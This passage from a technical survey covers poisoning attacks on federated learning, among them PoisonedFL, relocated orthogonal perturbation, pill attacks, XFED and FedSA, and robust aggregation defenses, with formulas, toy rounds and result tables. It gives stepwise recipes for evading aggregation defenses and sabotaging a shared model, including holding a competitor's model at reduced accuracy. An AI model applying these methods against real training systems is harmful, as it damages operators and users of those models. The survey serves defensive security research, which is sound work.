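Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with a new aggregation rule, centered clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result $v$ and measures how far each client's update $u_i$ lies from it. It shortens any difference longer than a radius $\tau$ to length $\tau$, then averages:

$$v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert u_i - v \rVert}\right) .$$

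The server can repeat this step from the new point, but one pass was usually enough in experiments. Each malicious client can move the result by at most $\tau/n$.

In the toy round, let the previous result be (1.0, 0.4) and $\tau$ be 0.5. All honest updates lie within $\tau$ of the previous result, so they count in full. If both malicious clients send (−100, −100), the server shortens their differences from the previous result to length 0.5 and returns (0.90, 0.37).

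Centered clipping uses the previous result but not the clients' identities, so the theorem still applies to it when clients send plain gradients. In the experiments, *A Little Is Enough* substantially damaged centered clipping without momentum, as it did the other robust rules. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, with momentum, the average squared length of the gradient falls toward zero at a rate of about $\sigma\sqrt{(1+m)/(nT)}$ over $T$ rounds, so no permanent error remains.

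The guarantee for centered clipping covers at most 10 percent malicious clients, and its error bound has a constant of 4,000. At 10 percent, the bound allows the aggregate to be 20 times as far from the honest mean as two honest updates typically are from each other. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

Karimireddy and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, with 25 clients and batches of 32 examples. They tested training without momentum and with momentum of $b = 0.9$ and $b = 0.99$ under *A Little Is Enough*, inner product manipulation and two cruder attacks. Momentum generally helped every aggregation rule, and centered clipping did best in almost all tests. Against the two optimized attacks, it performed almost as well as training without an attacker. The strength of *A Little Is Enough* in these runs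 is unclear, because the main text gives 5 malicious clients and the appendix gives 11. The appendix's $z$ of 1.06 is consistent with 11 malicious clients, since the formula would give only 0.25 for 5.

Özfatura and colleagues repeated the experiment with 5 malicious clients and confirmed that momentum helps. Under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, momentum of 0.99 raised accuracy from 37 to 85 percent with centered clipping and from 50 to 83 percent with the trimmed mean. Karimireddy and colleagues found that the clipping radius hardly mattered in tests without momentum. But in Özfatura and colleagues' tests on non-IID MNIST data with momentum of 0.99, a radius of 0.1 kept the model from learning properly even without an attacker.

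### Relocated orthogonal perturbation

Centered clipping limits how far an update can be from the server's previous result, but ignores its direction. Özfatura and colleagues exploited this with a three-step attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation. Every client receives the new model each round, so an attacker who knows the learning rate can work out the server's previous result from the last change in the model.

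1. The attacker picks a target direction, by default 90 percent the previous result and 10 percent the current honest mean.
2. It takes a vector of ones and subtracts the part that points along the target. What remains is perpendicular to the target, and the attacker scales it to a chosen length, by default 1.
3. It adds this vector to the previous result, and all malicious clients send the sum.

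The attack uses the form $\mu + \gamma p$, with the previous result in place of $\mu$ and $p$ perpendicular to the target. It always starts from the same vector of ones, so $p$ changes only as fast as the target does. Momentum reduces honest noise, but it also helps the attacker keep a steady direction because it makes the target change slowly.

Suppose the attacker in the toy round uses only the previous result, (1.0, 0.4), as its target. With a perturbation of length 0.5, both malicious clients send about (0.81, 0.86). The server does not clip these updates and returns (0.95, 0.60), about 0.12 from the honest mean. *A Little Is Enough* with $z = 0.25$ moves the result by only 0.02, because its shift depends on the spread of the honest updates.

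This difference explains the results on CIFAR-10 with IID data, where 5 of the 25 clients are malicious. The table gives accuracy in percent without momentum, with $b = 0.9$ and with $b = 0.99$. The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all updates.

| Rule | *A Little Is Enough* | Relocated orthogonal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Centered clipping, $\tau = 1$ | 36.9 / 80.1 / 84.6 | 22.8 / 46.2 / 48.9 |
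| Centered clipping, $\tau = 0.1$ | 40.7 / 72.2 / 80.1 | 20.3 / 39.8 / 64.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 49.6 / 71.8 / 82.9 | 60.7 / 61.9 / 65.9 |
| Geometric median | 31.9 / 32.3 / 72.3 | 37.8 / 43.3 / 52.6 |

With $b = 0.99$ and $\tau = 1$, the new attack has an impact of about 35 points. This is a fair test of the original defense because Karimireddy and colleagues used a radius of 100 with momentum computed as a running total, which is equivalent to a radius of 1 with momentum computed as an average when $b = 0.99$.

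The attack still needs several malicious clients when the honest ones use strong momentum. In the same setting, one malicious client left accuracy at 85.1 percent, two reduced it to 79.6 percent, and three to 65.9 percent. The attack's effect also depends on the task. With five malicious clients, accuracy was still 83.8 percent on Fashion-MNIST but fell to 26.4 percent on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. *A Little Is Enough*, which benefits from the lasting differences between clients, reduced accuracy on the non-IID data to 60.8 percent.

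Starting from the previous result makes the malicious updates inconspicuous. In one test with momentum of 0.99, their cosine similarity to the previous result averaged 0.27, compared with 0.04 for the honest mean, so a check on direction would have favored the malicious updates. Against centered clipping alone, the attacker probably does not need to make the updates inconspicuous, because the server would shorten even an enormous vector in the same direction to length $\tau$ and still add it. Perturbation lengths of 1, 10 and 100 all worked about equally well. The attacker also does not need to see honest updates, since using only the previous result as the target was nearly as effective.

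Özfatura and colleagues propose a defense that makes the center of the clipping harder to predict. The server sorts clients by how closely their updates align with the previous result and forms small random groups that mix clients from different parts of this order. It then clips each group's average in turn, centering the clipping on the result so far. With $b = 0.9$, this brought accuracy close to the level without an attack. They tested the defense against their own attack and four older ones, none of which was designed for random groups.

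### One random direction for the whole of training

PoisonedFL, the attack that Xie, Fang and Gong propose in their paper on multi-round consistency, makes accumulation the explicit goal. Moving a trained model far enough in a random direction reduces it to guessing. The attacker therefore draws a random sign, +1 or −1, for each parameter before the attack starts and never changes it. With $r$ for this vector of signs and $a_t$ for the server's result in round $t$, the aim over $T$ rounds is

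$$\max \Bigl\lVert \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t \Bigr\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Bigl(\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\Bigr) = r .$$

The attacker cannot know future rounds, so it pushes the result as far as possible along $r$ in each one. It needs only the models that the server sends to every client, not honest clients' updates or training data, so even fake clients can carry out the attack.

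Multi-Krum and similar rules would discard a malicious update that is too large or has an unusual pattern of magnitudes. The attacker therefore estimates a suitable size and pattern from the server's past results.

- For the relative size of each parameter's push, it takes the previous result, subtracts its own last update scaled to the same length, and uses the absolute values of what remains as an estimate of how honest updates look.
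- For the total length, it multiplies the length of the previous result by a factor that starts at 8.
- It then checks whether the attack is working by counting how many parameters have moved in the direction of $r$ over the last 50 rounds. If the server had filtered out every malicious update, about half would match by chance. Unless the count is high enough to have a probability of at most 1 percent under pure chance, the attacker multiplies the factor by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

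The test is very sensitive. In a model with a million parameters, 50.12 percent of matching signs are enough to count as success.

Xie, Fang and Gong tested PoisonedFL and reran older attacks in the same setup, with one malicious client for every five honest ones. Mouri and colleagues later included PoisonedFL in their own retest on IID data. The table gives attack impacts in points. "Best earlier attack" is the most damaging of the seven other attacks in Xie, Fang and Gong's experiments. Five of those seven had access to every honest update.

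| Data | Rule | Best earlier attack | PoisonedFL | PoisonedFL, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Multi-Krum | 4.7 | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| | Median | 4.0 | 81.8 | 8.3 |
| | Trimmed mean | 9.1 | 86.6 | 14.0 |
| | FLTrust | 9.1 | 85.2 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 10.3 | 55.3 | 3.5 |
| | Median | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.2 |
| | Trimmed mean | 33.1 | 55.3 | 50.9 |
| | FLTrust | 11.7 | 54.0 | 6.1 |

In the original experiments, PoisonedFL reduced nearly all of these models to random guessing. Across five datasets and eight defenses, another attack clearly did more damage in only two of 40 cases. One was the trimmed-mean defense on the Purchase dataset, where PoisonedFL had an impact of 45.5 points, about 16 points less than Fang and colleagues' attack.

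The trimmed mean gives the clearest evidence that direction matters. On CIFAR-10, a multiplier of 100,000 worked about as well against it as the carefully chosen one, because how far out malicious values lie doesn't affect the trimmed mean. Fang and colleagues' attack can therefore shift the result just as far in a single round, but its signs change as training proceeds, and it did far less damage on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the same experiments.

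If one sixth of clients are malicious and honest values are normally distributed, attackers can shift the trimmed mean by at most $0.35\,\sigma$ per parameter in each round. Honest clients can stop the drift only if their mean update is at least that large in the opposite direction. If the mean offsets the drift equally in every parameter, the spread of the honest updates must be no more than about 2.9 times the length of their mean.

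Mouri and colleagues report much lower figures, especially for Multi-Krum and FLTrust, which cast doubt on how general the result is. The number of rounds may explain part of the gap, since their CIFAR-10 run lasted 255 rounds, while Xie, Fang and Gong's measurements on MNIST span roughly 2,500. In a short run, the shifts have less time to add up, and the attacker has few separate 50-round periods in which to find a multiplier that Multi-Krum accepts. The gap is less likely to come from how non-IID the data was, since PoisonedFL worked equally well on IID data in the original CIFAR-10 tests.

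Mouri and colleagues' own attack, XFED, uses history only to choose the scaling factor. Each malicious client works alone, starts from its own honest update and moves against it. It uses the typical size and variability of the global model's past changes to estimate a plausible distance to move. On CIFAR-10, XFED had an impact of 51.2 points under the trimmed mean, about the same as PoisonedFL, and 21.9 under Multi-Krum. An attack can therefore do serious damage without a fixed direction or access to other clients' updates.

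### Defenses that follow clients over time

Defenses that track clients' past behavior can still fail if they check for the wrong pattern. FLDetector, one of the eight defenses in Xie, Fang and Gong's tests, flags clients whose updates are inconsistent with their own earlier ones. On CIFAR-10 it completely stopped Fang and colleagues' attack, but PoisonedFL, whose updates are unusually consistent, left the model no better than random guessing. Safeguard, a 2021 method that also uses past behavior, acts on each round's suspicions only from the next round on. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that malicious clients could exploit this delay by behaving well for 2,000 rounds, then sending enormous random vectors once, which permanently ruined the model.

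Xie, Fang and Gong also tested defenses designed against PoisonedFL. One counts how often the signs in each client's updates change from round to round, divides the clients into two groups by that count and removes the group with fewer changes. It detected the original attack. It failed when the attacker reversed a random 8 percent of its signs in each round and used tiny values for those parameters, and the attack still damaged the model. About 15 percent of the attacker's signs then change between rounds, so honest clients' signs must be similarly steady under attack, perhaps because those clients keep correcting for the same drift.

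A second defense looks for clients that send nearly identical updates. Adding different random noise to each malicious update defeated this defense, and the attack again damaged the model. Shrinking the model's total change at the end of training reduced the error somewhat, but the error remained high because shrinking the change does not alter its direction.

None of the eight defenses uses client momentum, the obvious countermeasure to small deviations in the same direction every round. With momentum of 0.99, the largest shift under the trimmed mean would fall from $0.35\,\sigma$ to about $0.025\,\sigma$ if the spread were all noise. But momentum suits systems in which the same clients take part every round, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' experiments, because a phone that the server samples once in a thousand rounds has no recent gradients to average.

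More recent work treats the problem as open. *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) cites PoisonedFL as a reason defenses need memory across rounds. It also describes malicious clients that disconnect and return with new strategies, which makes records of individual clients less useful. Shome and Eiers list multi-round consistency among the known forms of attack, but their 2026 defense calculates trust from the current round's updates alone. The defense had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 tests and was within 1.7 points of the best in the rest. Because it keeps no record of individual clients, the theorem on memoryless rules also applies to it.

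## Attacks rebuilt against newer defenses

Krum compares distances between updates, and the trimmed mean treats each parameter separately. Neither rule checks whether a group of updates is shifted in the same direction. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a rule that does, called divide-and-conquer (DnC), to defend against their own attacks.

### Divide-and-conquer and its adaptive attack

DnC has four steps.

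1. The server picks $b$ parameters at random and ignores the rest for now.
2. It subtracts the mean of all received updates and finds the direction $v$ in which the sampled updates vary most.
3. It gives each update the outlier score $\langle u_i - \bar{u}, v\rangle^2$, the squared length of its projection onto $v$, and drops the $c\,m$ updates with the highest scores.
4. It can repeat this with other random samples. It then averages the updates that survived every time, using all their parameters.

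In the tests on IID data, the server took one sample of 10,000 parameters to limit computation. It set $c = 1$, so it dropped as many updates as there were malicious clients.

DnC needs no sampling in the toy round. If both malicious clients send (−100, −100), DnC drops both and returns the honest mean, (1.0, 0.5). If they send the Min-Sum update, (0.72, 0.36), DnC instead drops the honest updates (1.2, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.8) and returns (0.87, 0.36). The Min-Max update, (0.63, 0.32), is farther from the honest mean but does less damage, because DnC drops one of its two copies and returns (0.89, 0.44), which is closer to the honest mean than the Min-Sum result.

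Shejwalkar and Houmansadr prove a condition under which this kind of filtering works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the malicious share, and let the variance of both the honest and the malicious updates be at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction. If the means of the two groups satisfy

$$\lVert \mu - \mu_{\text{mal}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon} ,$$

then some threshold on the projections separates them, with less than a share $\varepsilon$ of either group on the wrong side. For 20 percent malicious clients, the required distance is about $5.5\,\sigma$. A shift of $z\sigma$ in each of 10,000 sampled parameters has length $100\,z\sigma$, so even $z = 0.055$ would seem to be enough for detection.

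The condition describes whole distributions, however, and the server has only a few dozen updates. Under independent noise, each honest update has a noise vector of length about $\sigma\sqrt{b}$, nearly perpendicular to all the others. The malicious updates are identical and have no such noise, so $m$ copies together contribute $m z^2 b\sigma^2$ to the variation along their shared direction, while one honest update contributes $b\sigma^2$ along its own. DnC therefore finds the malicious direction only if $z$ exceeds roughly $1/\sqrt{m}$, or about a third for 10 malicious clients out of 50. Below that, $v$ aligns with the noise of honest clients and DnC drops honest updates. For the server's 40 honest updates, whose largest variance is about $280\,\sigma^2$, the proven condition guarantees detection only when $z$ is at least about 0.92.

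An attacker who shifts each parameter by just under $\sigma/3$ gets all 10 malicious updates included in an average of 40 updates, which moves the result by about $0.08\,\sigma$ per parameter. The trimmed mean allows a shift of $0.42\,\sigma$.

In the adaptive attack on DnC, the attacker sends $\mu + \gamma p$ and searches for the $\gamma$ that gets the most malicious updates past the filter. The attacker sees all honest updates and knows DnC's procedure, but not which parameters the server will sample. The table gives attack impacts in points when 20 percent of clients are malicious and the attacker has full knowledge. The last column shows how the best older rule did against the attack tailored to it.

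| Data and model | DnC, strongest non-adaptive attack | DnC, adaptive attack | Best older rule, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 4.3 | 6.1 | 36.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Purchase | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| MNIST | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

DnC improves results greatly on CIFAR-10. It had little room to do so on Purchase and MNIST, because AFA already lost only a few points there.

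The results were different on the non-IID FEMNIST data, where Min-Sum with full knowledge had an impact of 79.3 points and left the model with 7.3 percent accuracy. The adaptive attack had almost the same impact, 78.6 points, but Min-Max had an impact of only 13.8. Honest updates from different writers already point in several directions, so the direction of greatest variance no longer reveals the attacker. Without access to honest updates, no attack had an impact above 12.7 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried resampling, which mixes clients' updates before aggregation to make them more alike. Resampling raised that maximum to 79.1 points, probably because each malicious update then contaminated several of the mixed ones.

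### High-dimensional estimators and the cost of chunking

DnC is related to a family of estimators from robust statistics but takes less compute. With those estimators, an attacker who controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the vectors can provably move the result by at most the order of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the honest vectors' largest standard deviation in any direction, regardless of the number of parameters $d$. For the median and the trimmed mean, the corresponding bound is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$.

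These estimators find the direction of greatest variance. If the variance there is below a fixed multiple $k$ of the maximum variance of the honest vectors, they return the mean. Otherwise they remove or down-weight the vectors farthest out in that direction and repeat. The factor $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ comes from this threshold. If the malicious vectors sit together at a distance $\delta$ from the honest mean, they add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ to the variance. Staying below the threshold limits $\delta$ to order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The mean moves by $\varepsilon\delta$, which is then at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $k = 9$, the attacker can place its vectors $7.2\,\sigma$ from the honest mean and move the mean by $1.4\,\sigma$. This is the total over all parameters, whereas the trimmed mean allows a total of $420\,\sigma$ in a model with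 a million parameters and independent noise.

Exact methods for finding the direction of greatest variance take on the order of $d^3$ steps, or $10^{18}$ for a million parameters, so practical versions split each vector into chunks and run the estimator on each chunk separately. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, exploit this with HIDRA, an attack that causes nearly the largest possible error in every chunk at once. Errors in different chunks are perpendicular, so $K$ equally large ones combine to $\sqrt{K}$ times the error of one. With a million parameters in chunks of 1,000, the error is about 32 times the theoretical bound for the whole vector. For a fixed chunk size, the error grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$, as it does for the median.

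In several experiments with 20 percent of vectors corrupted, HIDRA reduced accuracy from over 80 percent to below 10 percent, while earlier attacks reduced it by less than 5 percent. The attacker knows the estimator and the variance limit. HIDRA also reaches the theoretical bound when there are few enough parameters to avoid chunking, so the theory is correct and the bound cannot be tightened much.

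Choudhary and colleagues call the bottleneck fundamental. They prove that, for a certain class of inputs, a fast estimator of this strength would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. But they note that approximate methods can find this direction in about $n^2 d$ steps. For 100 clients and a million parameters, that is $10^{10}$ steps, about as much work as computing Krum's pairwise distances, so a server with few clients does not need to chunk.

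Avoiding chunks would not fully restore the guarantee, because the bound would still grow with the size of the model. With far fewer clients than parameters, the largest variance among the honest updates is about $\sigma^2 d/n$, for the same reason as in the DnC calculation, so the bound becomes $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d/n}$. For 100 clients, this is ten times smaller than $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$.

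### Passing the clip or the filter

Many newer defenses either shorten long updates (clipping) or discard suspicious ones (filtering). Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, treat both as one problem. The attacker looks for the malicious update that lies as far as possible from the honest ones while staying within the defense's own threshold $T$:

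$$\max_{\gamma}\; \operatorname{dist}(u_{\text{mal}}(\gamma), u_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{dist}(u_{\text{mal}}(\gamma), u_j) \le T \;\text{ for every honest } j .$$

The distance can be an angle, a Euclidean distance or a length, depending on what the defense measures.

They apply this to FLAME, which clips updates to the median length and then groups them by angle; a filter that combines client momentum with the tightest group of $n - m$ updates; FLDetector; and clipping. Their attacks on the first three defenses plant backdoors and leave overall accuracy almost unchanged, so only the attack on clipping is untargeted. In their tests, an untargeted attack based on Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's framework failed completely against the first three.

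The clipping rule, as Yang and colleagues write it, shortens each update to length $\tau$ if it is longer and then averages. It therefore lacks two parts of Karimireddy and colleagues' method, which clips the distance from the previous round's result and uses client momentum. The attacker takes a randomly chosen honest update $u_b$ and sends

$$u_b - \gamma \operatorname{sign}(u_b), \quad \text{with the largest } \gamma \text{ that keeps the length at or below } \tau .$$

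Suppose $\tau = 1.5$ in the toy round, which leaves all honest updates intact. Both malicious clients start from (1.0, 0.4) and send about (−0.72, −1.32), and the server returns (0.51, −0.02). With the crude attack, the server shortens both copies of (−100, −100) to (−1.06, −1.06) and returns (0.41, 0.05), which is about as far from the honest mean. As with centered clipping, an attacker gains nothing by keeping its updates within the limit, because only their direction matters.

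The experiments support this. Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who does not know $\tau$ and guesses 1,000. The table gives accuracies in percent when 10 of 50 clients are malicious and the attacker has full knowledge.

| Server's $\tau$ | Fashion-MNIST: no attack / $\tau$ known / guess of 1,000 | CIFAR-10: no attack / $\tau$ known / guess of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 / 79 / 77 | 12 / 10 / 10 |
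| 1 | 84 / 73 / 75 | 40 / 32 / 9 |
| 10 | 84 / 40 / 10 | 66 / 11 / 13 |

The oversized update did about as much damage as the tailored one in four of the six cases and far more in the other two. The formula does not explain those two gaps, since the server should shorten both updates to the same length. Yang and colleagues print the same search procedure as Shejwalkar and Houmansadr. Its steps are too small, so the tailored attack may have stopped short of the limit.

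A small $\tau$ protects the Fashion-MNIST model but prevents the CIFAR-10 model from learning at all. The CIFAR-10 failure comes from the simplified rule, since centered clipping with momentum could still learn CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.1 in Özfatura and colleagues' experiments. Yang and colleagues' results therefore show that plain clipping is weak, but not that centered clipping with momentum is broken.

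Averaging updates in random groups before clipping did not help either. On FEMNIST with $\tau = 10$, accuracy fell from 92 percent to about 10 percent with every group size tested.

### Poison in a small part of the network

In *Poisoning with A Pill*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe that most attacks change every parameter, although a network's behavior depends mainly on some of them. Their method confines an existing attack to a thin path through the network, called a pill. The path has one neuron, or one channel in a convolutional layer, in each layer except the last two. In the last two layers, it has as many neurons as there are classes, so it can affect every prediction.

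1. The attacker picks a random neuron in the first layer and then moves through the network, choosing in each layer the neuron with the largest total connection weight from the previous choice.
2. It trains the model for extra rounds on its own clients' data, feeds the resulting update to an existing attack and keeps only the output for the pill's parameters.
3. It inserts these values into the mean of its clients' honest updates and pushes the weights that connect the pill to the rest of the network toward zero, so that honest training cannot interfere.
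4. It rescales the pill and the remaining parameters to make the direction look normal, then rescales the whole update to make its distance look normal.

The attacker needs no honest updates from other clients. The method exploits Krum's tolerance for a shift of length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which also lets through an update with one very large value. In a model with a million parameters, spreading this shift over 1,000 of them allows a change of about $32\,\sigma$ in each. Guo and colleagues found that Multi-Krum's distance scores for malicious updates matched those for honest ones throughout training.

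The table gives percentage error rates for AlexNet on IID CIFAR-10 data with 30 clients, 20 percent of them malicious. FLTrust weights each client's update by how well it agrees with an update the server computes on its own trusted data.

| Rule | No attack | Min-Max | Min-Max in a pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 50 | 46 | 90 |
| FLDetector | 49 | 52 | 90 |
| FLAME | 49 | 52 | 81 |
| Median | 55 | 57 | 80 |
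| Bulyan | 46 | 50 | 77 |
| FLTrust | 48 | 50 | 71 |
| Trimmed mean | 45 | 46 | 64 |
| DnC | 44 | 51 | 54 |

The trimmed mean does much better than Multi-Krum, as expected, because it limits the shift in every parameter. The median should benefit for the same reason, but it does worse than expected.

Guo and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 their method gets all four attacks they tried past all nine aggregation rules. This overstates the result for DnC, whose error under pill attacks was 51 to 54 percent on IID data and 51 to 58 percent on non-IID data, the lowest of any rule in every case. DnC's resistance is surprising because it examines a random sample of parameters, which contains few of the parameters in the pill.

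The gain over ordinary attacks also depends on a weak baseline. Min-Max alone had no effect on Multi-Krum here, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured an impact of about 30 points on the same dataset with the same type of network. Even without an attack, the model got roughly half its predictions wrong. The pill's absolute damage is still large and doesn't depend on the baseline attack being strong.

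On Fashion-MNIST, adding the pill raised the error by an average of 14 points when 10 percent of clients were malicious and about 28 points when 20 percent were. The average increase was also about 28 points when the server sampled 40 percent of clients in each round.

### Malicious clients that never communicate

Most attacks in this report require the malicious clients to pool their honest updates and agree on what to send. Mouri and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic at scale because it would require something like a botnet whose traffic a firewall could detect. In XFED, the malware on each device has access only to that device's data and the global models it has received, not to the aggregation rule or other clients' updates.

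The main difficulty is choosing the scaling factor without seeing how much honest updates vary. The malware records how each parameter of the global model has changed in past rounds and takes the median of those changes and their median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme rounds hardly affect. It then sets

$$\gamma = \lVert \mathrm{med} + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{mad} \rVert_2 .$$

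A common outlier test would cap $\lambda$ at about 5.2, and the experiments use 4. If a parameter's changes are only the averaged noise of 50 clients, their MAD is about $0.095\,\sigma$, so the attack allows about $0.38\,\sigma$, which is well within the spread of honest clients' updates.

The more effective of XFED's two directions is the inverse unit vector. In Mouri and colleagues' notation, a client sends its whole retrained model, so this vector points from the model toward zero. If their code follows the notation, the direction is nearly the same for every malicious client and changes little between rounds, because all clients start from the same global model. The malicious clients would then push the model in nearly the same direction without exchanging anything, and the shifts would add up over rounds as they do in PoisonedFL.

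The table compares XFED's impact on CIFAR-10, in points, with that of the best of six other attacks. Clipped clustering, SignGuard, FreqFed and FoolsGold are further filtering or weighting defenses, and MPAF is an attack that uses fake clients.

| Defense | XFED | Best other attack |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 67.5 | 62.2 (*A Little Is Enough*) |
| Clipped clustering | 63.2 | 20.1 (Min-Sum) |
| FoolsGold | 53.6 | 52.2 (MPAF) |
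| FreqFed | 29.9 | 17.2 (Min-Max) |
| SignGuard | 28.4 | 16.9 (Min-Sum) |
| Median | 26.1 | 38.2 (PoisonedFL) |
| FLTrust | 8.8 | 9.4 (MPAF) |

On MNIST, XFED was effective against five of these defenses when only 5 percent of clients were malicious. It also worked in a simulated system of 50,000 clients from which the server sampled 500 per round. Its impact there was about 65 points under clipped clustering and SignGuard, but 16 under Multi-Krum.

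FLTrust kept the impact of XFED below 9 points in every setting, though the pill results show that it does not stop every attack. Mouri and colleagues recommend it where the operator can collect trusted data, but the data must be representative. When they skewed the class balance of the trusted set on Purchase, accuracy fell from 73.9 to 61.9 percent. For operators without trusted data, they recommend Multi-Krum if fewer than 20 percent of clients are malicious.

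### Steering accuracy to a chosen level

An operator will notice a model that has collapsed, so a company that wants to harm a competitor might prefer to make the competitor's model 10 percent less accurate and keep it there. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such an attack, FedSA, based on sliding mode control, an engineering method for holding a system on a planned course despite disturbances.

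The attacker first prepares a reference model $\tilde{w}$ with the desired accuracy, for instance by stopping training early. Let $w_t$ be the global model and $e_t = \tilde{w} - w_t$ the remaining error. The attacker wants the error to follow

$$\dot{e}_t = -k e_t - C ,$$

where the dot means the rate of change, $k$ sets the speed and $C$ shifts the target. The error then settles at $-C/k$. With $C = 0$ and $k = 0.1$ per round, the distance to the reference model halves about every seven rounds.

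To enforce this course, the attacker adds up all past deviations from it in a quantity $s_t$ and changes the malicious models at the rate

$$u_t = \left[\frac{\partial \mathcal{A}}{\partial w'}\right]^{-1} \bigl( k e_t + \eta \operatorname{sign}(s_t) - \Theta_t + C \bigr).$$

The first factor corrects for how strongly the aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ responds to a malicious model $w'$, and $\Theta_t$ cancels the effect of the honest clients. Substituting this into the system makes $s_t$ shrink at the constant rate $\eta$, so it reaches zero at time $|s_0|/\eta$ and stays there. An attacker who does not know the rule estimates its response from changes in the result between rounds.

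Pan and colleagues prove that the error converges, and they report that FedSA reaches the chosen accuracy against various robust aggregation rules. By default, 10 percent of the clients in their experiments were malicious. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of small photographs, they found FedSA more effective than existing attacks in all settings.

The proof covers less than the title suggests. It assumes that the derivative of the aggregation rule with respect to the malicious model is continuous, and the formula also needs this derivative to have an inverse. Krum fails the continuity assumption because its output jumps when it switches from one client to another. Whenever a rule discards the malicious updates, the derivative is zero and so has no inverse.

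To hold the model at a point where honest updates would still improve it, the malicious clients must cancel the mean honest update in every round. Under plain averaging with 10 percent malicious clients, each must send the mean honest update reversed and multiplied by nine. Under the trimmed mean, they can shift a parameter by at most about $0.21\,\sigma$, so they can hold it only where the mean honest update for that parameter is smaller than that.

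The chosen accuracy comes from the reference model, not the control law. Changing $C$ during the attack shifts every parameter by the same amount, $C/k$, and the theorem does not relate that shift to a particular accuracy.

### Which attacks a defense has faced

The DnC experiments show why a defense should be tested against an attack designed for it. On CIFAR-10 with VGG11 and on Purchase, the adaptive attack had about twice the impact of the best existing attack. On FEMNIST, however, the generic Min-Sum attack did slightly more damage than the adaptive one.

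SignGuard shows the risk of preparing for known attacks. Its 2021 paper analyzed *A Little Is Enough* in detail, and in Mouri and colleagues' tests on MNIST, SignGuard lost only 5.3 points to that attack but 81.2 to XFED. FLAME similarly withstood the untargeted attack that Yang and colleagues tried, but lost more than 60 points on CIFAR-10 to both XFED and *A Little Is Enough* in Mouri and colleagues' experiments.

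Tests of recent defenses still rely heavily on older attacks. The *FedGraM* (2025) comparison described earlier used *A Little Is Enough*, Fang and colleagues' attack and Min-Max, all published at least four years before it. None was designed to account for FedGraM's check. Shome and Eiers' 2026 defense bases trust on the current round alone, so a natural adaptive test would be an attack that looks ordinary in each round but repeats its direction across rounds, as PoisonedFL does.

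Guo and colleagues reversed the usual test by giving the defender full knowledge of their attack. Their adaptive defense checked the cosine similarity and distance of each update, and it failed to stop the pill. However, the pill's last step adjusts those same two measures, so a check for unusually large changes concentrated in a few connected neurons would have been a harder test.

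## What determines how much damage an attack does

Much of the disagreement between the experiments described so far comes from their different settings. An attack's impact can change by tens of percentage points depending on how many clients are malicious, how much the clients' data differ, or how many clients take part in a round.

### The share of malicious clients

Fang and colleagues found that their attacks on MNIST became effective when more than 10 to 15 percent of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tailored attack on Krum needed only 5 percent, or two or three of 50 clients, to reduce a CIFAR-10 model to chance accuracy. The stronger attack explains part of the difference, but the aggregation rule also matters. The table gives the largest shift per parameter that an attacker can achieve with 100 clients, in multiples of $\sigma$, assuming the noise is independent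 and normally distributed.

| Malicious share | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 1.58 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.09 | 2.26 |

An attacker who controls few clients can do little damage under the median or the trimmed mean, and each additional client helps more than the last. Krum selects a single client's update, so honest updates don't dilute a malicious one, and an attacker with 5 percent of clients can shift the aggregate about four fifths as far as an attacker with 20 percent.

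Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum did not always get stronger with more malicious clients. The error rate fell when the share of malicious clients rose from 5 to 10 percent with logistic regression, and from 10 to 15 percent with the neural network. The researchers suspect this happened because Krum keeps only one update per round.

The total number of clients also matters to an attacker with partial knowledge. When Fang and colleagues kept the malicious share at 20 percent and added clients, their attack on the median grew stronger, probably because the attacker could estimate the direction of training from more updates.

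### Differences between clients' data

All the shifts in the table are multiples of $\sigma$, so an attacker can move the aggregate further when honest updates are more spread out. Fang and colleagues note that if all honest clients sent the same update, an attacker would have great difficulty moving the aggregate away from it.

In one set of experiments, error rates under the trimmed mean and the median rose as clients' data became less alike, while error rates under Krum fluctuated. Error rates also rose without an attack, so the attack did not cause all of the increase. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr measured attack impact, which excludes the increase that occurs without an attack. On both MNIST and Purchase, the impact of every attack they tested rose as clients' data became less alike.

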